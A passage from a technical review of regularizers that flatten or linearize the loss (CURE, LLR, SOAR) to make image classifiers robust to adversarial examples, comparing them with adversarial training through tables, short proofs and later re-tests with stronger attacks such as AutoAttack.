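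If so, x + hz is an FGSM example with a radius of 6.9/255, and CURE differs from FGSM training only in how it uses that point. FGSM training lowers the loss there, whereas CURE brings the gradient there closer to the gradient at the clean image. Mądry and colleagues had trained a wide network on FGSM examples at 8/255, and it reached 95.1% accuracy against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team cited this result to argue that CURE was not simply a form of weak adversarial training.

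The penalty also takes less computation than a strong attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for the penalty and around ten for the attack, though their count leaves out the extra work of differentiating through both gradients to update the weights. They add that CURE needs only 20 epochs of fine-tuning, while adversarial training starts from scratch. This second advantage is harder to accept, because their own first experiment fine-tuned a normally trained network on attacked images for the same 20 epochs.

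### How close CURE came to adversarial training

The team tested the CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255 with 20-step PGD. For SVHN, they used a ResNet-18 and tested it at a radius of 12/255 with the weaker 10-step PGD. They set the SVHN step to 1.25 and raised the penalty weight from 4 to 8 and then to 12 during fine-tuning.

| Network and test images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
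|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, clean | 96.3% | 91.1% | 93% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, attacked | 0.9% | 28.4% | 33% |

The abstract describes this robustness as "on par with adversarial training". The body describes it as "comparable" and later as "slightly worse", which fits the numbers better. CURE is less robust than adversarial training by 7.4 points on the ResNet-18, 4.4 on the WideResNet and 4.6 on SVHN. It achieves 83%, 90% and 86% of the gain that adversarial training makes over normal training. A trade-off with clean accuracy does not explain the shortfall, because the CURE network is also less accurate on clean images in the WideResNet and SVHN experiments.

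Even these shares depend on baselines that the CURE team did not run. They copied the CIFAR-10 figures for adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues, whose networks had different architectures. The 43.7% in the ResNet-18 row comes from a network that Mądry's paper calls "simple", with layers of 16 to 64 filters, while a standard ResNet-18 has 64 to 512. Trained normally, the simple network reached 92.7% clean accuracy, compared with 94.9% for the CURE team's ResNet-18. Mądry and colleagues also found that widening a network raised its robust accuracy, so an adversarially trained ResNet-18 might well have beaten 43.7%. If so, the true gap on that architecture is larger than 7.4 points. The comparison of wide networks is fairer, since both have up to 640 filters per layer. The SVHN baseline came from a 2018 paper by Jacob Buckman and co-authors about a different defense. Qin and colleagues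 later avoided this problem by writing their own implementation of CURE and running it beside other methods.

To compare curvature, the team used networks they had trained themselves. The sorted Hessian eigenvalues of the CURE network nearly matched those of the adversarially fine-tuned one, and plots of the loss around an image looked alike for the two. Over the ResNet-18's 20 epochs of training, the estimated Frobenius norm of the Hessian fell from about 7 to about 1 on their plot, while accuracy against PGD rose from near zero to about 36%. They estimated the norm from 100 random directions per image, so it would have fallen much less if the loss had become straighter only along the direction used in the penalty.

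If CURE matches adversarial training in curvature but not in robustness, then something besides curvature contributes to the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Under Theorem 1, the other candidates are a gentler slope and a larger loss margin. But the paper's data cannot establish that premise, because the two comparisons use different networks. CURE's eigenvalues match those of a network fine-tuned on DeepFool images, while the robust accuracies higher than CURE's come from networks trained by other researchers. The tables also don't allow a direct comparison of robustness between CURE and the fine-tuned network, because they give the fine-tuned network's accuracy only at 4/255 and CURE's only at 8/255.

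Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guess that the gap comes from higher-order effects of adversarial training that a second-order analysis misses, or from a poor choice of the penalty weight and h. The paper reports results for only one setting of these two values per CIFAR-10 network, so it's hard to say how much of the gap tuning would have closed. The form of the penalty makes the first guess plausible. The penalty compares the gradient at two points on one line, so it misses a loss that bends between them and straightens again. It also misses bending off the line, where PGD can go after its first step.

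### Checks for gradient masking

A penalty on changes in the gradient could produce a network whose gradients mislead an attacker, so the team tested the wide network with further attacks. PGD left 41.1% accuracy with both 40 and 100 steps, compared with 41.4% with 20 steps. They also used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which left 44.5% accuracy. SPSA estimates the gradient from the loss at random pairs of nearby inputs instead of computing it through the network, so misleading gradients do not stop it.

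Athalye and colleagues listed a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one as one of their warning signs, but here the gradient-free attack did worse. The team also compared the two attacks on each of 1,000 test images, using the difference between the logits of the true class and the adversarial class. The results were close for most images, but SPSA found a stronger perturbation than 100-step PGD for a few. Robust accuracy might therefore be slightly below 41.1% if images had to survive both attacks to count as robust, but the paper does not report this combined figure.

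These checks make severe masking in the wide network unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a moderate overestimate of its robustness. Running PGD for longer tests only whether it had enough steps, not whether its step size and loss suited the network. AutoAttack, which varies both, came out two years after CURE, and researchers have since re-tested CURE with stronger attacks. For the ResNet-18 on either dataset, the paper reports only PGD results.

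### What the penalty rewards besides flatness

The paper concludes that the drop in curvature during adversarial training is "not a mere by-product" but "a driving effect that causes the robustness to increase". Its closing section more cautiously describes a strong correlation between small curvature and robustness.

The claim that the penalty improves robustness is well supported. Fine-tuning a normally trained network with the penalty raised its accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from zero to between 36% and 41%. The paper reports no run of the same fine-tuning without the penalty, but 20 more epochs of ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce such a change. It is harder to attribute the improvement to lower curvature, because the penalty can fall for other reasons.

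The two-class linear classifier is an example, since its boundary is flat but its loss is curved. The slope of its loss is (1 − p)‖w‖, where p is the probability of the correct class. Suppose CURE probes with a step of h = 1 along the gradient, which points straight at the boundary. The penalty is then the squared difference between the slope at the image and the slope one unit closer to the boundary.

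| Distance to the boundary | ‖w‖ | Slope at the image | Slope after the step | CURE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.0224 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.189 | 0.0029 |

The penalty is above zero in every row, even though the classifier's score is linear. Doubling the distance to the boundary cuts the penalty about 26-fold and makes the classifier more robust. Halving the weights cuts it more than sevenfold but doesn't move the boundary, so the classifier is no harder to fool. Ordinary training works against smaller weights because they raise the loss on the clean image from 0.13 to 0.31, but a heavily weighted penalty can partly outweigh this. A deep network can lower the penalty in both of these ways, and also by making its logits more linear. Its accuracy under attack does not show which of these changes lowered the penalty.

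For images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, the loss gradient at the image is close to zero, so the penalty is roughly ‖∇ℓ(x + hz)‖², the squared slope at the shifted image. With two classes, that slope is small if the network is also confident and correct at the shifted image, or if its logits barely change with the input. It is large if the network is confidently wrong there and its logits are steep. So for these correctly classified images, CURE favors nearly the same outcome as adversarial training, even though it never directly minimizes the loss on attacked images.

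This is troublesome because the shifted image lies in the direction that a one-step attacker would choose. Theorem 1 and the measured alignment justify the choice on grounds of curvature alone. The near-identical results with the plain gradient direction do not rule out that CURE works by resembling an attack, because that is also an attack direction, the best single step under an ℓ2 limit. Random directions would have made a cleaner test. A penalty with random directions appears as an intermediate step in the derivation, but the paper gives no accuracy for a network trained with it. If such a network had been equally robust, the resemblance to an attack would be a much less plausible explanation.

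Training can also reduce the penalty by lowering the slope, meaning the norm of the gradient. Halving every gradient halves the difference between any two of them, which cuts the penalty to a quarter but leaves normalized curvature unchanged. By Theorem 1, a gentler slope increases the distance to an error, as lower curvature does. The paper tracks the Frobenius norm, ‖Hz‖ and robust accuracy through training, but not the norm of the gradient, and it does not compare CURE with a penalty on slope alone. Srinivas and colleagues, who class CURE as a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, later measured slope and curvature separately and found that the slope had fallen too.

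## Penalizing departures from linearity: the LLR experiment

CURE probes the loss along a single line, so it misses any bending elsewhere. At NeurIPS 2019, Qin and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, presented a penalty called the local linearity regularizer (LLR) that tried to fix this. LLR searches the whole permitted region for the point where the loss departs furthest from a straight line and penalizes that departure.

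### Linearity and the number of attack steps

The penalty grew out of a measurement. The team adversarially trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with between 1 and 16 PGD steps per batch, and tracked the local linearity measure γ on the training images. For an image x with loss gradient g,

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ |

The team searched for the largest gap between the true loss and its linear prediction by running 50 steps of PGD on the gap instead of the loss. This search can miss the true maximum, so the measured γ is a lower bound.

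| PGD steps in training | Size of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

γ has the same units as the loss, so the two can be compared directly. A ten-class network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so when γ is 10, the gradient at the image is almost useless for predicting the loss at the edge of the region. A γ of 0.1 is small compared with log 2 (0.69), the lowest loss at which an error can occur.

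Robust accuracy jumps from zero to 45.9% between two and four steps, and the next twelve steps add only 0.2 points. But this is the same kind of correlation as the drop in Hessian eigenvalues that led to CURE, and the team also responded by penalizing the quantity directly.

### Proposition 4.1 and the penalty

The penalty rests on a bound that Qin and colleagues call Proposition 4.1. For every perturbation δ within the radius,

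|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ(ε, x)

To prove it, add and subtract the linear prediction:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = g·δ + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ]

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the absolute value of the bracket is at most γ, its maximum. One of the paper's reviewers called the result trivial, and the proof is one line. Proposition 4.1 is still more dependable than Theorem 1 of the CURE paper, which describes a quadratic approximation of the loss, because it holds for any differentiable loss at any radius, however much the loss surface curves.

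The training objective follows the shape of the bound. With δ\* for the perturbation at which the gap is largest, the trainer minimizes the average of

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|g·δ\*|

where λ and μ are fixed weights. For each batch of images, the trainer

1. computes the clean loss and its gradient g;
2. draws a random perturbation δ for each image, uniformly from the permitted region;
3. moves δ uphill on the gap for a set number of steps, returning it to the permitted region after each one;
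4. adds λ times the gap and μ times |g·δ| to the clean loss, and updates the weights.

The search follows the gradient of the gap, which is ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x) up to sign. CURE penalizes the same difference. The gradient and the gap are both zero at δ = 0, so the search has to start elsewhere. Each step takes one new backward pass, as in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, training increased the radius gradually from 0 to 8/255 over the first 15 epochs.

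Both penalty terms contain the gradient g, and updating the weights requires differentiating them again, so the method needs a smooth loss. The team therefore replaced the usual ReLUs with softplus units at β = 1, which are much smoother than the β = 1,000 units that Srinivas and colleagues used.

The slope term puzzled another reviewer of the paper by Qin and colleagues. The goal is to keep g·δ small for every perturbation in the region, and the natural way to do that is to penalize the norm of g. LLR instead penalizes the slope only towards δ\*, the point of greatest departure from linearity. This limits the loss at δ\*, but another perturbation that departs less from linearity and has a steeper slope could raise the loss more. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the worst-case slope term would be ε‖g‖₁.

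### A small γ also limits the slope

Proposition 4.1 treats slope and departure from linearity as separate contributions to the loss. With cross-entropy loss they are not independent, and a penalty on γ alone also holds down the slope. Qin and colleagues prove this in their Proposition C.2. They approximate the loss by

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀGδ

where G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J is the softmax term of the input Hessian. If e(δ) is the error of this approximation and p_y is the probability of the correct class, then

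|g·δ| ≤ √( 2(γ + |e(δ)|) / p_y )

Their proof factorizes the matrix in the middle of G. A shorter proof treats the class probabilities as weights. Let Δₖ be the change in the logit of class k predicted by its gradient, and let m be the weighted average of these changes. Then g·δ equals m − Δ_y, the amount by which the correct class's change falls short of the average, and δᵀGδ equals the weighted variance of the changes. The correct class contributes p_y(Δ_y − m)² to that variance, so p_y(g·δ)² ≤ δᵀGδ. The approximation above gives ½δᵀGδ ≤ γ + |e(δ)|, and the two inequalities together give the proposition.

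For an image with p_y = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, and with no approximation error, the slope can add at most 0.47 to the loss. This limit scales with the square root of γ, so reducing γ a hundredfold reduces the limit only tenfold. The weak point is the error e(δ), which includes the curvature of the logits. That curvature need not be small in a deep network, and a small γ does not rule out a large error, because the curvature of the logits can cancel that of the softmax.

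There is a way around the approximation, because cross-entropy loss can't be negative. If δ is within the radius, so is −δ. The linear prediction at x − δ is ℓ(x) − g·δ, the true loss there is at least 0, and the two differ by at most γ. Hence

g·δ ≤ ℓ(x) + γ

and, with Proposition 4.1,

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ 2ℓ(x) + 2γ

In the example, where ℓ(x) is 0.105, the slope can add at most 0.21 and the loss cannot exceed 0.41 anywhere in the region, so no perturbation within the radius fools the network at that image. The same holds for any image where ℓ(x) + γ is below half of log 2, about 0.35.

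A network whose loss is low at an image and close to linear over the whole radius is therefore necessarily robust there. The low loss is essential, because dividing the logits by a huge constant brings γ close to zero but leaves a ten-class loss near 2.3, and the bound then excludes nothing. An experiment with LLR can show little about whether linearity of this kind would be sufficient for robustness, since that already follows from the bound. It can show whether training can produce such linearity on new images, how much searching this takes and how much clean accuracy is lost. It can't separate linearity from slope, since any network that achieves a small γ at low loss also has a small slope.

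### CIFAR-10 against the same architecture

The main comparison tested wide residual networks with 28 layers and eight times the standard width on all 10,000 test images, at a radius of 8/255. Besides adversarial training and CURE, it included TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that trains on clean images and penalizes the difference between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images. All four networks in the table below had softplus units.

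The strongest test was the multi-targeted attack, which Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) describe in detail in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Ordinary PGD raises the loss or the logit of whichever wrong class is ahead, which can lead it to a part of the allowed region that contains no errors. The multi-targeted attack runs PGD separately for each wrong class to push that class's logit above the correct one, and succeeds if any run changes the label. Gowal and colleagues proved that this always finds the best perturbation when the logits are linear in the input. On a random linear classifier with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starting points missed about 4% of the inputs whose label an attacker could have changed. They expected the multi-targeted attack to be strong on nearly linear networks too, though they could not prove it. The attack is therefore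 a suitable test for LLR networks, which should be easy to search thoroughly. Qin's team ran it with 200 steps from 20 random starts per class, or 180 runs per image.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

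LLR is 2.3 points more robust than adversarial training under the strongest attack, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Under 20-step PGD, adversarial training leads by 2.5 points. Its accuracy drops 8 points from PGD to the strongest attack, while the accuracy of LLR and CURE drops about 3 points each. Qin and colleagues suggest that some gradient masking may remain in adversarially trained networks, and that LLR avoids it by making the loss linear. But TRADES drops only 2.2 points without any explicit penalty on nonlinearity, so networks not trained for linearity can also have a small drop.

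The comparison also gives CURE an adversarially trained baseline of the same architecture, which its original paper lacked. CURE trails this baseline by 8.2 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.4 under the stricter multi-targeted attack, where it achieves 93% of the baseline's robustness. A published CURE network reached only 37.57% in the same test. The LLR team says its baselines outperform published results largely because of its learning-rate schedule, which resembles the one in TRADES. Some of the original shortfall therefore seems to have come from how the CURE team trained its networks rather than from the penalty.

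On a 40-layer network the results followed the same order, with 52.81% for LLR, 50.53% for TRADES, 49.79% for adversarial training and 45.51% for CURE. With ReLUs instead of softplus units, adversarial training reached only 46.89%, while TRADES did marginally better.

The lead over TRADES is the least secure of these results. The reviewer who had called the proposition trivial pointed out that well-trained TRADES networks usually have a clean accuracy of 84–85%, not the 87–88% in the comparison, and suspected that the team had not tuned TRADES's penalty weight to maximize robustness. The paper describes a sweep over LLR's weights but none over the weight in TRADES. It also reports that the published TRADES network, which has 34 layers and a clean accuracy of 84.91%, reached 52.58% accuracy under the same attack. This is within a quarter of a percentage point of the best LLR network, although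 the architectures differ.

The LLR network is the only model whose reported accuracy Croce and Hein could not lower with AutoAttack, which left it at 52.84%.

### ImageNet

LLR had its largest advantage on ImageNet, where adversarial training takes the most computation. The team trained 152-layer networks and tested them on the first 1,000 test images with an untargeted attack. They left out the multi-targeted attack because looping over 1,000 classes would have taken days even on 50 graphics processors. The comparison included a denoising network, which is adversarially trained and has added layers that filter noise out of its internal signals.

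| Radius and method | Attack steps in training | Clean | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255, denoising network | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| 4/255, LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255, adversarial training | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255, denoising network | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| 16/255, LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At 4/255, LLR was 7.3 points more robust than adversarial training and 3.5 points more accurate on clean images. LLR took 7 hours to train on 128 Google TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gap in robustness is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of images.

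It is harder to judge whether the baseline could have been stronger, since the team trained both 4/255 baselines itself. LLR's speed-up also depends on running adversarial training with 30 steps. On CIFAR-10, four steps had been nearly as good as sixteen, but the paper reports no ImageNet network adversarially trained with fewer than 30. Using only an untargeted attack probably did not favor LLR, at least if ImageNet resembles CIFAR-10, where the stronger attack reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained networks more than that of LLR networks.

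At 16/255, the radius other researchers usually used on ImageNet, the advantage disappeared. LLR was about as fragile as the published baselines, and its clean accuracy was 13 to 16 points lower. Qin and colleagues argue that this radius is too large for the task because the perturbed images no longer look the same to a person. In one photograph of a bobsled, the attack erased the curbs beside the track and added faint objects to the white background. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but it does not explain why LLR lost more clean accuracy than the other methods. A plausible reason is that keeping the loss linear over a region four times as wide is a much more demanding constraint than keeping it low there.

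### Removing the slope term and shortening the search

To see which part of the penalty mattered, the team trained networks with μ = 0, which leaves only the γ term. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under the multi-targeted attack dropped from 51.13% to 49.38%, and clean accuracy dropped from 86.83% to 84.75%. These small drops agree with Proposition C.2, which implies that penalizing γ already limits the slope. The network trained with only the γ penalty was still slightly more robust than the adversarially trained one.

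The slope term mattered much more on ImageNet at 4/255. Without it, robust accuracy dropped from 47.0% to 41.3%, only 1.6 points (16 images) above adversarial training. Most of LLR's advantage on ImageNet therefore came from the explicit penalty on slope, not from the penalty on departures from linearity. This is consistent with the proposition, because its limit on the slope is loose when the network gives the correct class a low probability, which is common with 1,000 classes and a clean accuracy near 70%.

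The team also shortened the search to one or two steps on CIFAR-10, again with γ alone, and compared the results with adversarial training that used equally short attacks.

| Training method | Search steps | Clean | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| LLR, γ alone | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| LLR, γ alone | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% |

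With two steps, adversarial training, which searches for the highest loss, produced a network with no robustness, while LLR, which searches for the largest gap, produced one that kept 44.5% accuracy under attack. The two-step LLR network also had test-set γ values similar to those of a network adversarially trained with 20 steps, whereas two-step adversarial training left γ much higher. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that linearity itself contributes to robustness, because the two methods used the same architecture and number of steps and differed in what they searched for and penalized.

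A single step from a random start evidently finds too little of the departure from linearity for the penalty to work. The network stays accurate but vulnerable, and its loss is presumably linear at the points the search reaches and curved elsewhere. Adding steps beyond two still matters. For its best CIFAR-10 results the team used 10 steps on the 28-layer network and 15 on the 40-layer one, which is more than adversarial training seems to need on that dataset. The method saves computation on ImageNet but not in the best CIFAR-10 runs.

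### An independent implementation that fell short

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, wrote their own version of LLR and got far worse results. They compared it with several other methods while studying whether robust networks must lose clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.031 (nearly 8/255), their LLR network had 91.44% clean accuracy but only 14.58% under a multi-targeted attack. Their adversarially trained network had 83.51% clean accuracy and 42.11% under the same attack. LLR also trailed adversarial training on MNIST, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet, where it reached 50.2% compared with 81.9%.

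The most likely explanation is that the penalty failed to make the loss locally linear. The LLR network classified 100% of the clean training images correctly but only about 16% of them under attack, so it was fragile even on the images used to compute the penalty. The adversarially trained network classified about 91% of the training images correctly under attack, and its weakness was in generalizing to new ones. By the bound 2ℓ(x) + 2γ, an image with almost no clean loss can have an adversarial example only if γ is at least about 0.35. If the clean training losses were as low as perfect accuracy suggests, the loss around most training images must have been far from linear. Yang and colleagues did not report γ, so this is an inference.

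Their recipe differed from the original in several ways that could have affected the results. They trained without momentum or weight decay, both of which Qin's team used, and do not mention softplus units. They do not state the penalty weights for the image datasets, ran each experiment once, and say they were not trying to get the best performance from any method. The failure counts against treating LLR as an easy replacement for adversarial training, though it is not a counterexample to the claim that linearity makes networks robust. Good results appear to depend on settings that an outside group did not reproduce.

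### How much of LLR is adversarial training

LLR trains on a worst-case point that it finds by search, so it is a less pure test of the geometric explanation than CURE, which takes a single fixed step. One reviewer of the paper by Qin and colleagues asked why minimizing an upper bound on the rise in loss should work better than minimizing the rise itself, as adversarial training does. Some algebra shows how close the two objectives are. Let w be the weight on the clean loss. Suppose that at δ\* the true loss lies above its linear prediction and the slope leads uphill, which is what happens with a linear classifier that labels the image correctly. The absolute values then drop out, and the objective becomes

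λℓ(x + δ\*) + (w − λ)ℓ(x) + (μ − λ) g·δ\*

For ImageNet at 4/255, the team used w = 3, λ = 3 and μ = 6. The clean loss cancels, leaving 3ℓ(x + δ\*) + 3g·δ\*, which is adversarial training at δ\* plus a penalty on the slope in that direction. For CIFAR-10, they used w = 2, λ = 4 and μ = 3, which gives 4ℓ(x + δ\*) − 2ℓ(x) − g·δ\*. The loss on the perturbed image has the largest weight here. Wherever the two conditions hold, LLR lowers the loss on perturbed images almost as directly as adversarial training does, but it chooses those images by the size of the gap rather than the size of the loss.

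The remaining difference is the sign of the last term. With γ alone, μ is zero and the term is −λg·δ\*, so for a given loss at the perturbed point, the penalty is smaller when the gradient at the clean image predicts that loss. The kind of bending that masks gradients after weak adversarial training widens the gap between the actual and predicted loss, so LLR penalizes it if the search finds it. This would explain why two steps were enough for LLR but not for adversarial training, and it fits the team's description of LLR as a way to prevent gradient masking.

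The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than CURE's. Making the loss linear allows a search that needs less computation to replace one that needs more, and the resulting networks are at least as robust as those trained against a strong attack. The experiment doesn't show how much robustness comes from linearity itself, because the penalty also lowers the slope and the loss on perturbed images. A penalty that measured linearity without looking for the worst point would remove part of this overlap. Researchers working on single-step training later built one, ELLE (2024). According to *SORA* (2026), it compares the loss at three randomly chosen points on a line and needs no search.

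## Stronger attacks and formal guarantees

Most of the robust accuracies reported for CURE and LLR come from attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, and both methods train the network to change that gradient. This makes them more prone to gradient masking than adversarial training with a strong attack. The loss is almost flat at an image that the network classifies correctly and very confidently, even if the logits are steep there. Training can therefore lower a penalty on slope or curvature at the image just by raising the network's confidence. PGD starts at or near the same image, so it then has little gradient to follow. Raising confidence at the image does not by itself lower the loss in adversarial training with a strong attack, because that loss is measured at the point where the attack ends.

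CURE and LLR reduce the risk by measuring the loss some distance from the input, CURE after one fixed step and LLR at the worst point its search finds. Stronger attacks can test whether that was enough. But a failed attack cannot rule out adversarial examples, so other researchers have used bounds on curvature to prove that none exist.

### AutoAttack on the published networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on two CURE networks that the CURE team supplied and on the published 40-layer LLR network, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The last row of the table shows an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues.

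| Network | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 36.65% | 33.70% | 34.08% | 43.46% | 33.70% |
| CURE, WideResNet | 41.4% | 41.72% | 38.50% | 38.97% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| LLR | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

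The CURE networks lost 2.6 and 2.9 points, about as much as the adversarially trained network. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss almost exactly reproduced the scores that the CURE team had reported, so more steps and a better step size would not have changed their result. The drop came from a different objective. The logit-ratio attack picks a wrong class t and maximizes

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

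where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. It does this for nine wrong classes in turn. Scaling up the logits does not weaken this attack.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of the four attacks on every network in the table. With severe gradient masking, it would probably have been stronger than the gradient-based attacks. The LLR score held up because Qin and colleagues had already tested their network with the multi-targeted attack, which took far more computation than AutoAttack does. A network that Alvin Chan and co-authors trained with a regularizer on its Jacobian (the matrix of the logits' input gradients) did worse, with its robust accuracy falling from a reported 15.5% to 0.26%.

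The re-tests also include a fairer baseline for the smaller CURE network, a ResNet-18 that Eric Wong and co-authors adversarially trained with a one-step attack that takes little compute. Their network had an accuracy of 83.34% on clean images and 43.21% under AutoAttack, while the CURE ResNet-18 had 80.41% and 33.70%. CURE's shortfall under attack on this architecture is therefore 9.5 points, rather than the 7.4 implied by the CURE paper's own comparison.

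LLR's largest advantage was on ImageNet, a result Croce and Hein did not re-test. Its 47.0% accuracy at 4/255 was measured with an untargeted attack. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, Croce and Hein's logit-ratio attack left 32.0% accuracy when untargeted and 27.7% when aimed at specific wrong classes. The LLR figure is probably also a few points too high, though the figures for the baselines it beat likely are too.

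In 2020 LLR was close to the best result on CIFAR-10. Only four of the other 24 networks in Croce and Hein's main comparison at 8/255 were more robust, and three of those four used extra data or pre-training. The best of them reached 59.53%. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an online list of benchmark results, gives higher AutoAttack accuracies for later networks: 66.1% for one from 2021, and 70.7% and 71.1% for two from 2023. The list has no network newer than 2023, so the record in 2026 may be higher. These three networks are adversarially trained and have 70 layers and 16 times the standard width, while the LLR network has 40 layers and eight times the standard width. Much of the 18-point gap may therefore come from scale, so it is a poor measure of how flattening compares with adversarial training.

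### SOAR and the penalty that vanishes

CURE penalizes an estimate of curvature but not the slope. In *SOAR* (second-order adversarial regularization), Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) set out to penalize both the slope and the curvature in the second-order approximation of the loss. They wanted an upper bound on the damage an attacker could do, so that training could minimize the bound without running an attack.

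With a first-order approximation, the bound on the increase in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, and Ma and colleagues call a penalty on this quantity FOAR. With the Hessian H included, the attacker maximizes g·δ + ½δᵀHδ over all perturbations δ within the limit, which is NP-hard. Their derivation uses three steps to avoid solving this problem.

1. Enlarge the permitted region. The set of perturbations with ℓ∞ norm at most ε lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius √d·ε.
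2. Pack the gradient and the Hessian into one matrix M, which has H in its main block, g along its last row and column, and 1 in the corner. If δ′ is the perturbation with an extra entry of 1, the increase in the loss is ½δ′ᵀMδ′ − ½.
3. Bound δ′ᵀMδ′ by the squared length of δ′, at most dε² + 1, times a measure of the size of M. For this they use the average of ‖Mz‖ over random normal vectors z.

The bound on the approximate loss is then

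ℓ(x) + ½(dε² + 1) · average of ‖Mz‖ − ½

The last step is slightly wrong as stated, because the average of ‖Mz‖ can be as little as 0.80 times the largest eigenvalue of M. In one dimension, with ε, slope and curvature all equal to 1, the approximate loss rises by 1.5, but the formula's bound is only 1.10. This probably matters little in training, since enlarging the region in the first step usually loosens the bound by more than this error. Training estimates the average from a single random z and a difference of two gradients, and using more samples did not help noticeably.

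Ma and colleagues then found a more serious problem by working through logistic regression, the two-class linear classifier. Let p be the probability of the correct class. The bound on the increase in loss becomes

√d·ε(1 − p)‖w‖ + ½dε² p(1 − p)‖w‖²

Both terms contain 1 − p, so the penalty approaches zero as the classifier becomes confident. In the earlier example, the image is at distance 2 from the boundary and tripling the weights changes no decision. For a perturbation of ℓ2 length 2, the true worst-case increase in loss is 0.57 with the original weights and 0.69 with the tripled ones, but the formula gives 0.45 and 0.06. Training on this penalty would therefore favor the larger weights, although they make the true increase slightly larger.

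The same thing happened in deep networks when Ma and colleagues evaluated the gradient and Hessian at the clean image. The networks became nearly 100% confident, and the penalty lost its effect. The researchers point out that the expansion is not the cause, because it is exact for any perturbation if the Hessian is taken at the right point between the image and the perturbed image. They therefore evaluated the gradient and Hessian at a point where the network is less confident, which they found by starting at random within ε/2 of the image and taking one gradient-sign step of size ε/2. SOAR minimizes the sum of the ordinary loss and the penalty at this point.

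This repair weakens SOAR as a test of the geometric explanation. SOAR differentiates along random directions, which would have made it a cleaner test than CURE, which uses the attack direction. But SOAR also trains on images from a one-step attack, so an increase in robustness could come from either the regularizer or those images.

The team trained a small ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 with each method and averaged the results over three runs. They also tried to compare SOAR with CURE and LLR but could not reproduce either method's published results. Yang and colleagues had also failed to reproduce LLR's. The table shows accuracies at 8/255.

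| Attack | Adversarial training | FOAR | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.64% | 65.84% | 87.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 42.86% | 32.28% | 56.06% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 41.57% | 31.15% | 53.40% |
| Auto-PGD, logit ratio, targeted | 38.99% | 27.56% | 18.25% |
| FAB | 39.68% | 27.92% | 20.22% |
| Square Attack | 47.84% | 35.92% | 35.94% |

Against PGD, SOAR seemed to beat adversarial training by 13 points while also being more accurate on clean images. Running PGD with 1,000 steps or 50 restarts lowered SOAR's accuracy by less than two points. SimBA, which uses only the network's output scores, left it with 68.57% accuracy. But Square Attack, which also uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 35.94%, and the targeted logit-ratio attack reduced it to 18.25%, less than half the figure for adversarial training. Square Attack's advantage over PGD suggests that SOAR masks gradients.

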